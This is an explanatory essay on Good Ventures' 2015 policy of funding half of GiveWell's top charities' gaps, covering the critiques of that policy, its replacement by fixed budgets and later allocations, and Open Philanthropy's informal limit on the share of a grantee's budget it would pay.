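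GiveWell called the total of the must-fund gaps *X*. *Y* was the total of all the gaps, including the must-fund ones, that met two conditions: they had to be significantly better uses of money than giving cash to extremely poor people, and they had to suit individual donors so well that GiveWell would be happy to offer them nothing else. GiveWell included the second condition because other donors' incentives matter less when a project has no other likely supporters.

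Good Ventures would give the larger of *X* and half of *Y*:

Good Ventures' total = max(*X*, *Y* / 2)

GiveWell's ranking of the gaps shows where the numbers came from. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Funding gap, in order of priority | Size | Counted in *X* | Counted in *Y* | Good Ventures' grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deworm the World, capacity-relevant | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Against Malaria Foundation, capacity-relevant | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
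| GiveDirectly, incentive | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SCI, incentive | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GiveDirectly, capacity-relevant | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Deworm the World, execution level 2 | 3.2 | – | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation, execution level 1 | 43.8 | – | 43.8 | 16.3 |
| SCI, execution level 1 | 4.9 | – | 4.9 | 0 |
| Against Malaria Foundation, execution level 2 | 24.0 | – | 12.0 | 0 |
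| Total | 100.8 | 24.9 | 88.8 | 44.4 |

Half of *Y* was $44.4 million, well above *X*, so Good Ventures gave $44.4 million. The must-fund exception did not change the total that year. It would have mattered only if must-fund gaps had made up more than half of *Y*.

A must-fund gap could be one where money would do less immediate good than elsewhere. GiveDirectly's $8.8 million gap was must-fund and the Against Malaria Foundation's $43.8 million gap for mosquito nets wasn't, although GiveWell thought nets were about ten times as cost-effective as cash. GiveWell gave the two gaps equal priority because it expected GiveDirectly's growth to have benefits beyond those of the cash itself.

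Cassidy had expected a different formula, in which Good Ventures paid for all the must-fund gaps and then half of everything else in *Y*. This would have come to $56.85 million, or $12.45 million more. Another reader, Martin Randall, had assumed GiveWell meant this. Karnofsky answered that GiveWell wanted individuals eventually to cover half of the entire pool, including the must-fund gaps, so if Good Ventures paid for all of those gaps, they counted towards its half.

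The choice of what to include in *Y* probably mattered more than this. GiveWell counted half of the ninth gap without explaining why it stopped there. Including all of it would have raised Good Ventures' total to $50.4 million. If GiveWell had included every gap at the three health charities, along with GiveDirectly's two must-fund gaps, *Y* would have been about $153 million, and half of that would have been about $77 million. The charities were less likely to need the lower-ranked funding that year, which may be why GiveWell left those gaps out. Still, GiveWell had considerable freedom to define the total that "half of the gap" was based on.

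### Why half?

GiveWell didn't know what share of the gap Good Ventures should fund in the long term. It chose 50 percent largely because it didn't want to base the figure, or seem to base it, on how much it expected individuals to give. If Good Ventures gave more whenever individuals were expected to give little, individuals could get Good Ventures to pay more by giving less, which is the problem with funging. Half also seemed reasonable for one major donor with a lot of money and strong confidence in the charities, with all other donors together responsible for the rest.

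This was stricter than the practice of 2013 and 2014, when forecasts of individual giving affected grant sizes. It also meant accepting that many gaps would stay open. GiveWell expected other donors to give about $15 million by the end of January 2016. Even if all of it went to gaps in *Y*, about $29 million of *Y* would remain unfilled.

### Dividing up the money

GiveWell divided the $44.4 million by starting with the highest-priority gaps and working down the list until the money ran out. It could instead have had Good Ventures fill the must-fund gaps and then pay half of each charity's remaining gap, which would have left plenty for individuals to fund at every charity. The results would have been fairly similar that year.

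The first four gaps took $16.1 million, which left $28.3 million for the next three. These three were tied, so GiveWell gave each the same amount until one was full. Deworm the World's gap was full after each had received $3.2 million. GiveDirectly and the Against Malaria Foundation then got another $5.6 million each, which filled GiveDirectly's gap. The last $7.5 million went to the Against Malaria Foundation, for a total of $16.3 million in this round.

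Good Ventures (2015) followed the recommendation exactly and also gave $250,000 to each of four "standout" charities that had fallen just short of GiveWell's top list. The Against Malaria Foundation received $22.8 million in all and still needed $27.5 million to close its level 1 gap. GiveWell told individual donors to give there first. It considered Deworm the World just as good a charity but ranked it third for individuals, because Good Ventures had already filled its most valuable gaps.

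The policy did little to limit Good Ventures' share of any one charity's income. According to GiveWell's records for 2015, Good Ventures gave 27 percent of the money that SCI received through GiveWell's recommendations, 60 percent of the Against Malaria Foundation's and 91 percent of Deworm the World's. The charities also had other income, so Good Ventures' shares of their whole budgets were lower.

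### The ceiling of 5 percent of capital

GiveWell also set Good Ventures' overall giving budget for that year at 5 percent of the available capital. The Open Philanthropy Project was still learning how to spend Tuna and Moskovitz's money well, and GiveWell expected the percentage to rise as the project improved.

It chose 5 percent partly because US private foundations must pay out at least that much each year, so staying below it would be cautious by most foundations' standards. The legal minimum had little direct effect, since most of the money was still the couple's personal wealth. GiveWell also thought 5 percent was close to the return the couple could expect on their investments after inflation, so giving away that much each year would keep their capital roughly constant.

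GiveWell would have reduced the formula's figure if it had exceeded this ceiling, but $44.4 million was far below it. Cassidy estimated the ceiling at around $250 million, assuming the couple had at least $5 billion to give, and Karnofsky agreed that the budget wasn't a major constraint. Good Ventures could easily have afforded all $88.8 million of *Y*.

### Keeping to the rule in 2016

In June 2016 the Against Malaria Foundation ran short of money, and GiveWell had to decide whether to stick to the split. The charity had signed two large agreements in new countries that year, which settled GiveWell's main doubt about whether it could use more funding. It needed $11.3 million for net distributions in two more countries and would very likely have to slow down without the money, according to GiveWell's *Mid-year update to top charity recommendations* (2016). GiveWell estimated that the charity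 saved a life for about every $3,500 it spent. At that rate $11.3 million would save about 3,200 lives, though GiveWell warned donors not to take such estimates literally.

The must-fund exception didn't apply, because GiveWell no longer thought any of its top charities had a capacity-relevant gap. It recommended no further grant from Good Ventures, which had already paid its "fair share" in November, and asked individual donors to fill the gap. By the end of the year Good Ventures had replaced the formula with a fixed budget of $50 million, which GiveWell announced in *Our updated top charities for giving season 2016* (2016).

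## Was the split a sound rule, and what replaced it?

Good Ventures used the 2015 formula for one giving season. The blogger Ben Hoffman wrote the most detailed criticism of it, *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*. He started from the ordinary view that a donor who thinks a charity is excellent, and can easily afford to fund it, should do so.

Tuna and Moskovitz had around $10 billion to give away, and the top charities' funding gaps in 2015 totaled roughly 2 percent of that. Good Ventures could have closed every gap without shrinking its capital, so paying only half needs a justification. When Hoffman asked people in the effective altruism movement for one, they tended to switch between explanations that couldn't all be true.

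### Would the money do more good later?

Good Ventures might have held back because it expected to find better grants in future. In the second part of *GiveWell*, a longer series of posts, Hoffman distinguished a bold version of this claim from a mild one.

Neither version supports paying half. On the bold version, Good Ventures' other grants would do more good than the top charities, so it should give the top charities nothing, or at least cut its giving until they are again the better use of money. On the mild version, the top charities are the best thing Good Ventures can fund, but other donors' alternatives are even worse than its own, so it should pay as little as it can while other donors still cover the rest.

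Hoffman found the bold version plausible but thought it fitted badly with how Open Philanthropy worked. He argued that if large sums do more good per dollar than small ones, Open Philanthropy should give its money to bigger institutions, such as the Gates Foundation or the US National Institutes of Health. If large sums do less good per dollar, its last dollar will achieve less than a small donor's, so it should give more money to people it trusts to pass it on. This argument is a bit too simple, because a funder's returns could rise while it learns a field and fall afterwards.

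By December 2016, Karnofsky leaned towards the bold version. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) asked how much good the "last dollar" would do, meaning the last of the couple's money, which they might give away decades later. In 2015 he had assumed it would do about as much good as giving cash to a very poor person, which made most of the top charities look several times better by comparison. Now he could imagine it doing far more, because he might come to put more weight on future generations or on animals, a cause such as AI risk might need billions of dollars, or something nobody had thought of might come up.

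As a rough illustration, he gave each of these four possibilities an independent 10 percent chance of making the last dollar five times as valuable as a gift to a top charity. The chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. Even if the last dollar achieved nothing otherwise, its expected value would be 0.34 × 5, or about 1.7 times that of a gift to a top charity.

With four 5 percent chances, the same calculation gives about 0.93, plus whatever the money achieves if none of them comes true. The answer therefore depends heavily on guesses. Karnofsky called his view very tentative and expected it to change, but it was enough to undermine the 2015 formula, which GiveWell had based on the assumption that filling any gap in *Y* was better than saving the money.

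### Would other donors have taken advantage?

GiveWell's own argument was mostly about bargaining power. If Good Ventures promised to fill every funding gap, other donors could spend their money on something else and leave Good Ventures to pay.

In the third part of *GiveWell*, Hoffman compared this to a prisoner's dilemma played many times. Players of that game often do well with tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Good Ventures could fund the charities fully, ask past donors what they were now doing with their money, and pull back only if those donors turned out to be shirking. Hoffman thought other donors might respond to generosity with generosity of their own, and found it odd to assume the worst before trying.

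The comparison doesn't quite fit. In GiveWell's story of Alice and Bob, if Bob holds back, Alice does best by filling the gap. If she punishes Bob by holding back too, she gets 6 points instead of 10 and the charity gets nothing. Good Ventures also faced thousands of donors, and it couldn't punish those who had stopped giving without hurting the charities that the others still supported. One commenter, who consulted for Open Philanthropy, added that if two donors like the same charity but have different second choices, full cooperation wouldn't leave either paying for it alone.

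Nobody had much evidence about what other donors would do. An employee of an Open Philanthropy grantee understood that a number of donors had already stopped funding work that Good Ventures was excited about, because they assumed Good Ventures would end up paying for it. Hoffman had the impression that other donors' gifts were growing, and was baffled that GiveWell hadn't mentioned the withdrawals in 2015 if they had happened.

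Hoffman also suggested that Good Ventures could begin by paying only the part of a charity's funding gap that it expected other donors to leave, then fill any remaining gap after the giving season. This would avoid giving the charity too much, but it's close to the "top up" that Good Ventures had rejected in 2013.

### Is half a fair share?

Hoffman thought half was far too low even if Good Ventures should pay only its fair share. Spending 5 percent of $10 billion each year would be $500 million. Other donors gave about $40 million on GiveWell's advice in 2015. If each side paid in proportion to these sums, Good Ventures' share would be 500 / (500 + 40), or about 93 percent. Hoffman suspected that other donors had given an unusually large amount in 2015, but assumed their giving would still grow, and put the fair share at "well in excess of 80%".

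Half of *Y* was $44.4 million, while 80 percent would have been $71 million and 93 percent about $82 million.

However, the $500 million is what Good Ventures could give to all causes in a year, while the $40 million counts only other donors' gifts to GiveWell's charities. If those gifts were a tenth of the donors' total charitable giving, that total would be $400 million, and Good Ventures' share of the combined amount would be 500 / 900, or about 56 percent. Hoffman suggested surveying donors about their whole charity budgets, which would have given a better figure.

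Hoffman's other check compares the share of charitable money that Good Ventures and individual donors gave to the top charities. Good Ventures gave them about $50 million, or 10 percent of the $500 million. Someone who earns $80,000 and gives $8,000 of it to charity would match this by giving $800 of the $8,000 to the top charities. Hoffman guessed that GiveWell's donors were already giving substantially more than their share by this standard.

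Karnofsky replied that GiveWell had expected individual giving to grow, and to grow less if Good Ventures fully funded the top charities. He also still objected to basing the share on what individuals currently gave. He guessed that 50 percent was within the range of fair long-term shares. He thought full funding would have put Good Ventures' own money to slightly better use but pushed other donors to give elsewhere, where their money would have done less good. He guessed that this loss was bigger than the gain.

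Individual giving did grow. Other donors gave $516 million on GiveWell's advice in 2025. If we use that figure in Hoffman's calculation and leave Good Ventures' $500 million unchanged, Good Ventures' share falls to 49 percent. But Good Ventures also gives more now, and using the roughly $800 million it gave through Coefficient Giving in 2025, its share is about 61 percent. Most of the growth in individual giving also came after GiveWell had dropped the split, so it can't show that the split made donors give more.

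One participant in an EA Forum discussion was surprised to find almost no public analysis of whether splitting was right or what the best ratio was. The participant suggested that more donors, both large and small, might join the movement. If Good Ventures paid 80 or 100 percent, small donors might spend more time looking for new charities, some of which Good Ventures could later support. The participant thought easily enough money was at stake to justify a serious investigation. Another person replied that coordination between donors was already too burdensome and that new charities had plenty of places to apply for money.

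Michael Dickens had proposed an experiment in a comment on GiveWell's 2015 post. Good Ventures could promise to fill one charity's funding gap and offer matching for another, then see how donors responded. As Dickens partly acknowledged, the result would have been hard to interpret because the charities were so few and so different, but it would still have been more evidence than anyone had.

In 2016, Karnofsky spent nearly all of the time he had set aside for the top-charity grants on coordinating with other donors. He later called this a mistake, because he thought the value of the last dollar mattered more.

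### Influence on donors and the independence of charities

GiveWell hoped to guide much more money in the future than it did in 2015. People who got used to giving on its advice might give more later, but they might lose the habit if Good Ventures filled every funding gap.

In the fourth part of *GiveWell*, Hoffman thought the best way to attract donors was to achieve an obvious success. If the top charities could use only a few hundred million dollars a year, Good Ventures could afford to fund them fully for a very long time, and there would be little reason to recruit more donors. If they could grow a lot, Good Ventures could pay for a dramatic success and use it to attract donors. Hoffman cited an estimate from the 2015 Global Burden of Disease study that neglected tropical diseases killed about 850,000 people a year. At $5,000 per life saved, preventing all those deaths would cost about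 $4.2 billion.

That figure is very rough. It applies the cost per life saved in a few unusually good programmes to a whole group of diseases, and relies on a disease not coming back once it has been eliminated from an area. Hoffman offered it partly to show that GiveWell's cost estimates were hard to reconcile with its talk of a bottomless need.

Hoffman also thought that partial funding misled donors, who would naturally conclude that Good Ventures considered the top charities among its best options but couldn't afford to fund them fully. He called this "funding gap theater" and suggested offering refunds to anyone who felt misled. The accusation is a bit harsh, since GiveWell had published its reasons. But after Karnofsky changed his mind in 2016, it was no longer clear that Good Ventures did consider the top charities among its best options.

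A charity might also do worse if it depended on one donor. When GiveWell took the Against Malaria Foundation off its list in 2013, donors who had followed GiveWell's advice still gave the foundation millions. A single large donor could have cut off all of the foundation's funding at once.

Hoffman agreed this was a fair concern, but saw no reason to apply the same rule to every charity. GiveWell could ask each charity how much it was willing to take from one donor, and Good Ventures could promise to withdraw gradually. The split was also a poor way to protect independence, since Good Ventures could still be by far the largest donor to a charity, as it was with Deworm the World.

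### What happens when unfilled gaps roll over?

GiveWell favored splitting partly because an extra $1,000 from a small donor would add $1,000 to a charity's total. Shulman (2016), on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, pointed out that this may be true only for one season. If nobody fills a gap this year, it may still be there next year, when Good Ventures recalculates its half.

Suppose a charity has a $16 million funding gap that never expires, and Good Ventures pays half of what remains each year. A small donor gives $1 million just after Good Ventures' first grant. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

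| Year | Good Ventures gives without the donor | Good Ventures gives with the donor | What the donor has added to the charity's total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

For every extra dollar the small donor gives, Good Ventures gives 50 cents less the next year, 25 cents less the year after, and so on. After *n* years, the cuts total 1 − 1/2ⁿ of the donor's gift, which approaches the whole amount. If Good Ventures instead paid 80 percent of each year's gap, as Hoffman's fair share would suggest, it would offset 80 percent of the gift after one year and 96 percent after two.

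The donation still gets money to the charity sooner and leaves Good Ventures more for other grants. Shulman, who was consulting for GiveWell on the Open Philanthropy Project, thought those grants had a good chance of doing more good than the Against Malaria Foundation. But a donor who chose the Against Malaria Foundation may not agree, and GiveWell had told donors that splitting would avoid this kind of funging.

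Much depends on whether a need lasts. If a charity must pay for a net distribution this spring or cancel it, next year's grant can't replace a gift made now. If needs lapse gradually, with a fraction *d* of the unfilled gap disappearing each year, the donor adds 2*d* / (1 + *d*) of the gift in the long run. Shulman worked out three cases:

| Share of the unfilled gap that lapses each year | What a $100 gift adds in the long run |
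|---|---|
| 10 percent | $18 |
| 25 percent | $40 |
| 50 percent | $67 |

The gift makes a difference only to the extent that it pays for something that would otherwise never have been funded. When needs have predictable deadlines a year or so away, the donor may add very little, because the charity can use new money for the oldest needs first. Shulman imagined $100 million of new needs each year, with Good Ventures paying half of everything outstanding. Good Ventures would give $50 million in the first year, $75 million in the second, and eventually about $100 million a year, always in time to meet the older needs before they expired.

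A growing charity is different because, if it uses an early gift to expand, it may have a larger funding gap the next year, and Good Ventures would then give more. One reader raised this, and Shulman agreed that it could reduce the displacement. If the gift made the next year's gap larger than it would otherwise have been, it would even bring in extra money from Good Ventures.

GiveWell could have dealt with the problem by splitting only the *new* part of each year's gap. Anything other donors had left unfilled in earlier years would then stay unfilled unless they filled it later. GiveWell could also have estimated how much funging to expect and offset it with matching. Either approach would have given Good Ventures less control over how much each charity received.

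The series in the table never started. Good Ventures didn't pay half of the gap in 2016, so people who gave in 2015 didn't lose half of their effect through the formula. GiveWell could still direct less of Good Ventures' money to a charity that had plenty of money left over.

### A budget replaces the formula

In December 2016, Karnofsky recommended that Good Ventures give the top charities $50 million, regardless of the size of their funding gaps. Berger and Hassenfeld recommended the same amount.

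Even if the last dollar would probably do more good than a gift to the top charities, Karnofsky saw reasons for Good Ventures to give them $50 million. He thought the usual case for spreading money across different moral outlooks justified only the first $10 million to $20 million. He supported the rest mostly out of caution. His view had changed within a year and might change back, and the difference between giving as little and as much as possible could be over $100 million a year. Charities and other donors couldn't plan around swings that large. He was also uncomfortable giving almost nothing to proven ways of helping very poor people in order to save money for speculative projects.

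Good Ventures could be this cautious because it was still giving less than 5 percent of its capital. The $50 million was close to what it had given at the end of 2015, so the split still influenced the figure even though nobody used the formula any more.

Karnofsky still favoured splitting as the default for difficult coordination problems elsewhere. For the top charities, he considered splitting irrelevant to the amount that year. GiveWell later explained, in a note added to its 2015 post, that Good Ventures now set a budget with Open Philanthropy based on its total giving and priorities.

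If Good Ventures will give $50 million regardless of what others do, a small donor can't reduce that total by giving, this year or next. Shulman's critique makes this advantage of a fixed budget clear. The disadvantage is that nobody has promised to fill any particular part of the funding gap.

### From $50 million to $1 billion

Support for GiveWell's recommendations then rose and fell with Good Ventures' wealth and Open Philanthropy's other plans. It was about $55 million in 2019 and $100 million in 2020. In 2021, Good Ventures announced $300 million for that year and tentative plans for $500 million in each of 2022 and 2023, but it gave $350 million in 2022. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy committed a total of $300 million for 2023 through 2025.

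GiveWell (2025) hadn't expected this support to continue after 2025, but that December Coefficient Giving committed $175 million for 2026. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) explains the decision by comparing the two organizations' funding bars, the minimum cost-effectiveness each requires of a grant. If GiveWell has to turn down projects that are more cost-effective than the weakest ones Coefficient Giving funds, Coefficient Giving can do more good by moving money to GiveWell until the two bars are equal.

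Comparing the bars takes some judgement. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell had each examined a sample of the other's grants, and disagreed more than before about Coefficient Giving's riskier ones. Coefficient Giving gave equal weight to both teams' views and revised its estimate of how much GiveWell's grants improved health. Together these changes made GiveWell's recommendations look 44 percent better than under the old comparison.

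In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised the commitment for that year from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) called this a "one-off surge rather than a new steady state". Coefficient Giving made the increase mainly because it now expected much more money for global health, both from Good Ventures and from others. It wanted to pay for good projects before they became harder to find, and to help charities grow enough to use the later money. It also thought that advanced AI might make the world much richer and reduce the need for this kind of giving. But much of the expected money depended on very volatile assets and might never arrive.

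Coefficient Giving halved its bar for global health and wellbeing, from about 2,000 to 1,000 in its own units. At the new bar, a dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Coefficient Giving estimated the new bar at about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell had lowered its own bar from 8 times the benchmark to 6 earlier in the year. By this conversion, GiveWell's weakest grants were still about a third more cost-effective than Coefficient Giving's weakest, and Coefficient Giving said this might lead it to send GiveWell even more money.

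Basing the amount on funding bars also brings back some of the funging that GiveWell tried to avoid in 2015. If other donors give GiveWell more, it can fund more projects and lower its bar, so Coefficient Giving has less reason to give. In 2024, GiveWell raised $307 million from other donors, well below its median forecast of $421 million. Coefficient Giving cited this shortfall as a reason for the $175 million, though a less important one than the new comparison of cost-effectiveness.

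### Did other donors give less when Good Ventures gave more?

GiveWell's yearly figures give some idea of how other donors responded, but GiveWell has changed what it counts. Its older figures show "money moved", the donations it believed it had influenced. Its newer figures show "funds raised", which also includes money it hasn't yet granted and gifts towards its own costs.

The figures for 2013 to 2015 come from GiveWell's records of money moved, and those for 2019 from its annual review. *Outreach Update for Board* (Arjmand and Hassenfeld, 2022) is the source for other donors in 2020 and 2021, and its figures are early estimates of funds raised. The later figures come from GiveWell's report for 2023, *Metrics Report 2024* (2025) and *Metrics Report 2025* (2026). Starting in 2022, each year runs from February to the following January. The first column of amounts includes everything from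 Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (later renamed Coefficient Giving).

| Year | Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, $ million | Other donors, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 9 | 8 |
| 2014 | 15 | 13 |
| 2015 | 70 | 33 |
| 2019 | 55 | 83 |
| 2020 | 100 | 136 |
| 2021 | 300 | 240 |
| 2022 | 350 | 253 |
| 2023 | 100 | 255 |
| 2024 | 108 | 307 |
| 2025 | 100 | 516 |

Other donors clearly didn't stop giving when Good Ventures gave more. In 2015 and again in 2021, Good Ventures and other donors both increased their giving sharply. When Open Philanthropy cut its support by $250 million in 2023, other donors gave almost exactly what they had given the year before. They gave far more in 2025, although Coefficient Giving's contribution had barely changed.

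These figures could easily hide a smaller effect. If other donors withheld 20 cents for every extra dollar from Open Philanthropy, its $200 million increase in 2021 would have reduced their giving to GiveWell by $40 million. They gave $104 million more that year, but perhaps they would otherwise have given $144 million more.

The changes in what GiveWell counts are a bigger problem. Its total for 2020 was $236 million in Arjmand and Hassenfeld's paper, about $268 million in GiveWell's answer to a board member, and $293 million in GiveWell's report for 2021. In that report, the 2021 total is $595 million. Subtracting Open Philanthropy's $300 million leaves $295 million from other donors, so their giving would have fallen by $42 million in 2022, while Open Philanthropy gave $50 million more. A single 2021 gift of $53 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum,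 accounts for the fall, which otherwise looks like displacement. Without it, other donors gave slightly more in 2022 than in 2021.

The two groups also affected each other through GiveWell's fundraising. Other donors' giving was flat from 2015 to 2017, and Open Philanthropy had decided to put most of its money into other causes, so GiveWell built a fundraising team. A drop in support from Open Philanthropy could therefore lead to more money from others because GiveWell asked for it, even if no donor had been waiting for a funding gap.

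Open Philanthropy's large grants also brought in some donors. Its 2021 announcement led to an article in the *New York Times*, and gifts from new donors who mentioned press coverage rose from $450,000 to $1.2 million. This is small compared with the $240 million other donors gave, but it's the kind of response Hoffman had hoped for.

Both groups probably give more when share prices are high, so their giving could rise together even if one group's donations were displacing the other's. Other donors also sometimes give less than GiveWell expects. According to *GiveWell raised less than its 10th percentile forecast in 2023*, GiveWell had expected about $330 million from them that year and put the chance of getting less than $260 million at only 10 percent. They gave $255 million, and the post's author didn't know why.

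Finally, the table doesn't always list a commitment under the year donors learned about it. GiveWell counted the $300 million that Open Philanthropy announced in 2023 as $100 million in each of three years. A donor deciding what to give in 2025 had known about that year's $100 million since 2023.

### Should other donors now give elsewhere?

The $1 billion commitment made this a practical question for GiveWell's other donors. Coefficient Giving conceded that extra money given through GiveWell would do less good than in the past couple of years. It thought going elsewhere was partly "perfectly rational" for some funders, but that giving the change too much weight would be a mistake. Donors could still help GiveWell and its grantees prepare for larger sums. And since Coefficient Giving was trying to equalise GiveWell's bar and the bar for its own global health grants, it didn't think donors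 should switch between the two because of the news.

One critic, who runs a competing global health fund, pointed out that $1 billion was about as much as GiveWell expected to grant in all of 2026. They advised people giving thousands of dollars to carry on, because projects at 6 times GiveWell's benchmark were still excellent, but said people giving millions could probably do more good by helping other organisations prepare for future funding. The head of Fortify Health, a charity that GiveWell funds, welcomed the commitment but worried that a rush of money would favour large organisations over small, experimental ones.

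A GiveWell employee, speaking personally, objected to treating GiveWell's plans as fixed. Earlier in the year, many people had assumed GiveWell couldn't grant more than $500 million to $600 million. When it expected more money, it found more projects, and its forecast roughly doubled. The critic answered that GiveWell had often granted less than it received, so donors could reasonably wait to see whether it met the new target.

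The critic's numbers match the record. In 2025, GiveWell raised $616 million and directed $427 million to charities. But GiveWell tries to start each year with enough money to cover that year's grants, so it normally has a lot left over after a good year. The surplus doesn't show that GiveWell has run out of worthwhile projects, though it does mean that someone who gives in 2026 may be paying for grants in 2027.

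The fall in GiveWell's threshold is a better guide to what an extra gift achieves. The threshold fell from 8 times the benchmark to 6, so a project that only just qualifies for funding now does about a quarter less good per dollar. A donor with another option worth 7 times the benchmark now has a reason to leave GiveWell, but one whose best alternative is worth 5 times should stay. GiveWell has promised to tell donors if it comes to think they have more effective options.

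## What has Open Philanthropy said about its share of a grantee's budget?

The 2015 split covered only GiveWell's top charities. Open Philanthropy also gave to think tanks, campaigns and research groups that its own staff chose, and it never published a formula for how much of their budgets it would pay. But its staff explained many individual grants, and those explanations show roughly what the policy was.

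### Whole gaps, with exceptions

In 2015, GiveWell expected that concern for other donors' incentives would often mean leaving part of a funding gap unfilled. By that December, Open Philanthropy's staff often recommended filling all of a gap they liked with a single grant. Karnofsky gave this as the reason there weren't many places for individuals to give when Open Philanthropy first suggested some. Staff were still giving this warning in 2019. Filling a whole gap doesn't necessarily mean paying for most of a budget, unless the organisation is new and has no other donors.

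The exceptions in 2015 were mostly larger organisations. Berger planned to recommend $1 million a year for three years to the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. The center had told Open Philanthropy that it would ideally take no more than $2 million a year in unrestricted money from any one source, and its largest unrestricted funder, the Hewlett Foundation, gave $1.2 million. Berger called his own figure a bit arbitrary. He guessed that the center would benefit in the long run from having many donors, and he didn't want it to become reliant on Open Philanthropy. He evidently didn't think dependence was equally bad everywhere, since he had seen no particular problem with Good Ventures paying most of GiveWell's operating costs.

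Chloe Cockburn, who led Open Philanthropy's work on criminal justice, recommended $1.75 million for the Alliance for Safety and Justice, which campaigns to reduce imprisonment in US states and hoped to raise over $10 million. Open Philanthropy's budget for the cause was the main limit on the grant. Without that limit, Cockburn would have recommended $5 million, but would still have wanted to leave room for other funders. Cockburn thought a dollar from an individual probably helped the alliance more than another dollar from Open Philanthropy.

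Staff sometimes limited Open Philanthropy's funding because they hoped to attract other funders. Open Philanthropy planned to match up to $1 million in gifts to Fed Up, a campaign to influence the US Federal Reserve, because Berger wanted more funders to take an interest in monetary policy. Toner explained in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that Open Philanthropy might pay only part of what a grantee asked for and see whether anyone else contributed. This also tested whether the project needed Open Philanthropy's money.

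The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a group of former US officials, shows how such a test could turn out. Open Philanthropy gave it $1.3 million in 2016 and expected other organisations to provide the rest. By December they hadn't, and staff were considering giving more. Karnofsky's review of the year lists $1.8 million for the panel, which suggests that Open Philanthropy did.

### Half becomes the usual limit

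Open Philanthropy staff began to mention a specific share in their December 2016 giving suggestions. Lewis Bollard, who led the work on farm animals, recommended that small donors support Compassion in World Farming USA, although Open Philanthropy was already paying roughly half of the group's budget. Bollard felt unable to go much higher, partly because of the public support test, a US tax rule on how widely a charity must draw its support, and partly because of "a desire to avoid being the overwhelming funder of any group".

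In the same post, Nick Beckstead discussed 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. He was enthusiastic about the organisation and sat on the board of its parent charity, but he wrote that Open Philanthropy wouldn't want to provide more than 50 percent of the organisation's funding "in any case", for "coordination/dependence reasons".

Some of Open Philanthropy's partial grants were unrelated to the grantee's other income. It gave $500,000 a year to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group that could have used $1.5 million. Staff had strong reservations about the institute's research and chose an amount they thought would signal their mixed opinion. A partial grant could therefore mean that the grantee needed more donors or more convincing research.

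Open Philanthropy stated the limit most clearly in March 2017, in a post about questions it hoped researchers would study. In *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking*, Muehlhauser (2017) wrote that Open Philanthropy typically avoided providing more than 50 percent of an organisation's funding, because the funding would then be "fragile". It had sometimes filled a funding gap only until it was giving as much as all the other donors combined.

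Muehlhauser wasn't sure this was a good idea. Some donors might wait for Open Philanthropy to decide, so that the funding gap looked bigger, while others might rush to give first, so that it had more to match. He cited the economist S. Nageeb Ali's view that academics had hardly studied this kind of coordination between donors.

Open Philanthropy made at least one exception, as "typically" implied. That same month, Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that its grant had made up 54 percent of the Alliance for Safety and Justice's 2016 income. He cited this as evidence of impact. The alliance had worked on an Illinois law that it expected to reduce the state's prison population by about 3,000, and Karnofsky thought this work would probably not have happened without the grant. A funder that pays for most of an organisation can more easily take credit for its successes,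 but the organisation has more to lose if the funder leaves.

The percentage also depends on the period it covers, which Muehlhauser didn't specify. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of £1.62 million to an Oxford research centre with an annual income of about £1 million. If the centre kept raising £1 million a year elsewhere, the grant would be 62 percent of its total income over one year but 35 percent over three. Most of the money was for reserves, so the longer period is probably fairer.

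### How the limit worked at 80,000 Hours

Open Philanthropy applied the limit most precisely to 80,000 Hours. It gave the organisation $1,125,000 in 2017, and Open Philanthropy (2017) explained how it would set the next grant. It would pay the smallest of three amounts:

- $1.25 million
- whatever 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017
- whatever would bring 80,000 Hours' bank balance to $3.75 million

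Staff expected this to come to between $750,000 and $1.25 million. In the end, the amount from other donors was the smallest, and Open Philanthropy gave $510,000.

Other donors had given 80,000 Hours about $1 million in the year to February 2017, so their giving fell by about half around the time Open Philanthropy made its first large grant. The formula then reduced the second grant as well. Some donors may have decided that 80,000 Hours no longer needed them. Its staff, with more money in the bank, may have spent less time on fundraising, or one or two large donors may have stopped giving for unrelated reasons. A single case isn't enough to establish the cause, but staff had clearly not expected other donors to give so little.

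The formula also didn't keep Open Philanthropy at half of each year's income. In 2017 its grant was 69 percent of the money 80,000 Hours received from it and other donors. If we compare both grants with the two years of donations that came before them, Open Philanthropy's share is about 52 percent. Matching last year's donations keeps a funder near half over time, but its share in any one year can be much higher or lower.

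### Karnofsky's account in 2021

Many people in effective altruism came to believe that Open Philanthropy would never pay more than half of a grantee's budget. In August 2021, on the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, Rob Wiblin asked Karnofsky a listener's question about whether this rule still held. If it did, people who took well-paid jobs in order to donate could provide the other half.

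Karnofsky replied that it had only ever been "a nervousness thing". He compared the stories he had seen online to a game of telephone. Open Philanthropy already provided more than half of the funding for many effective altruism organisations, and sometimes 95 percent.

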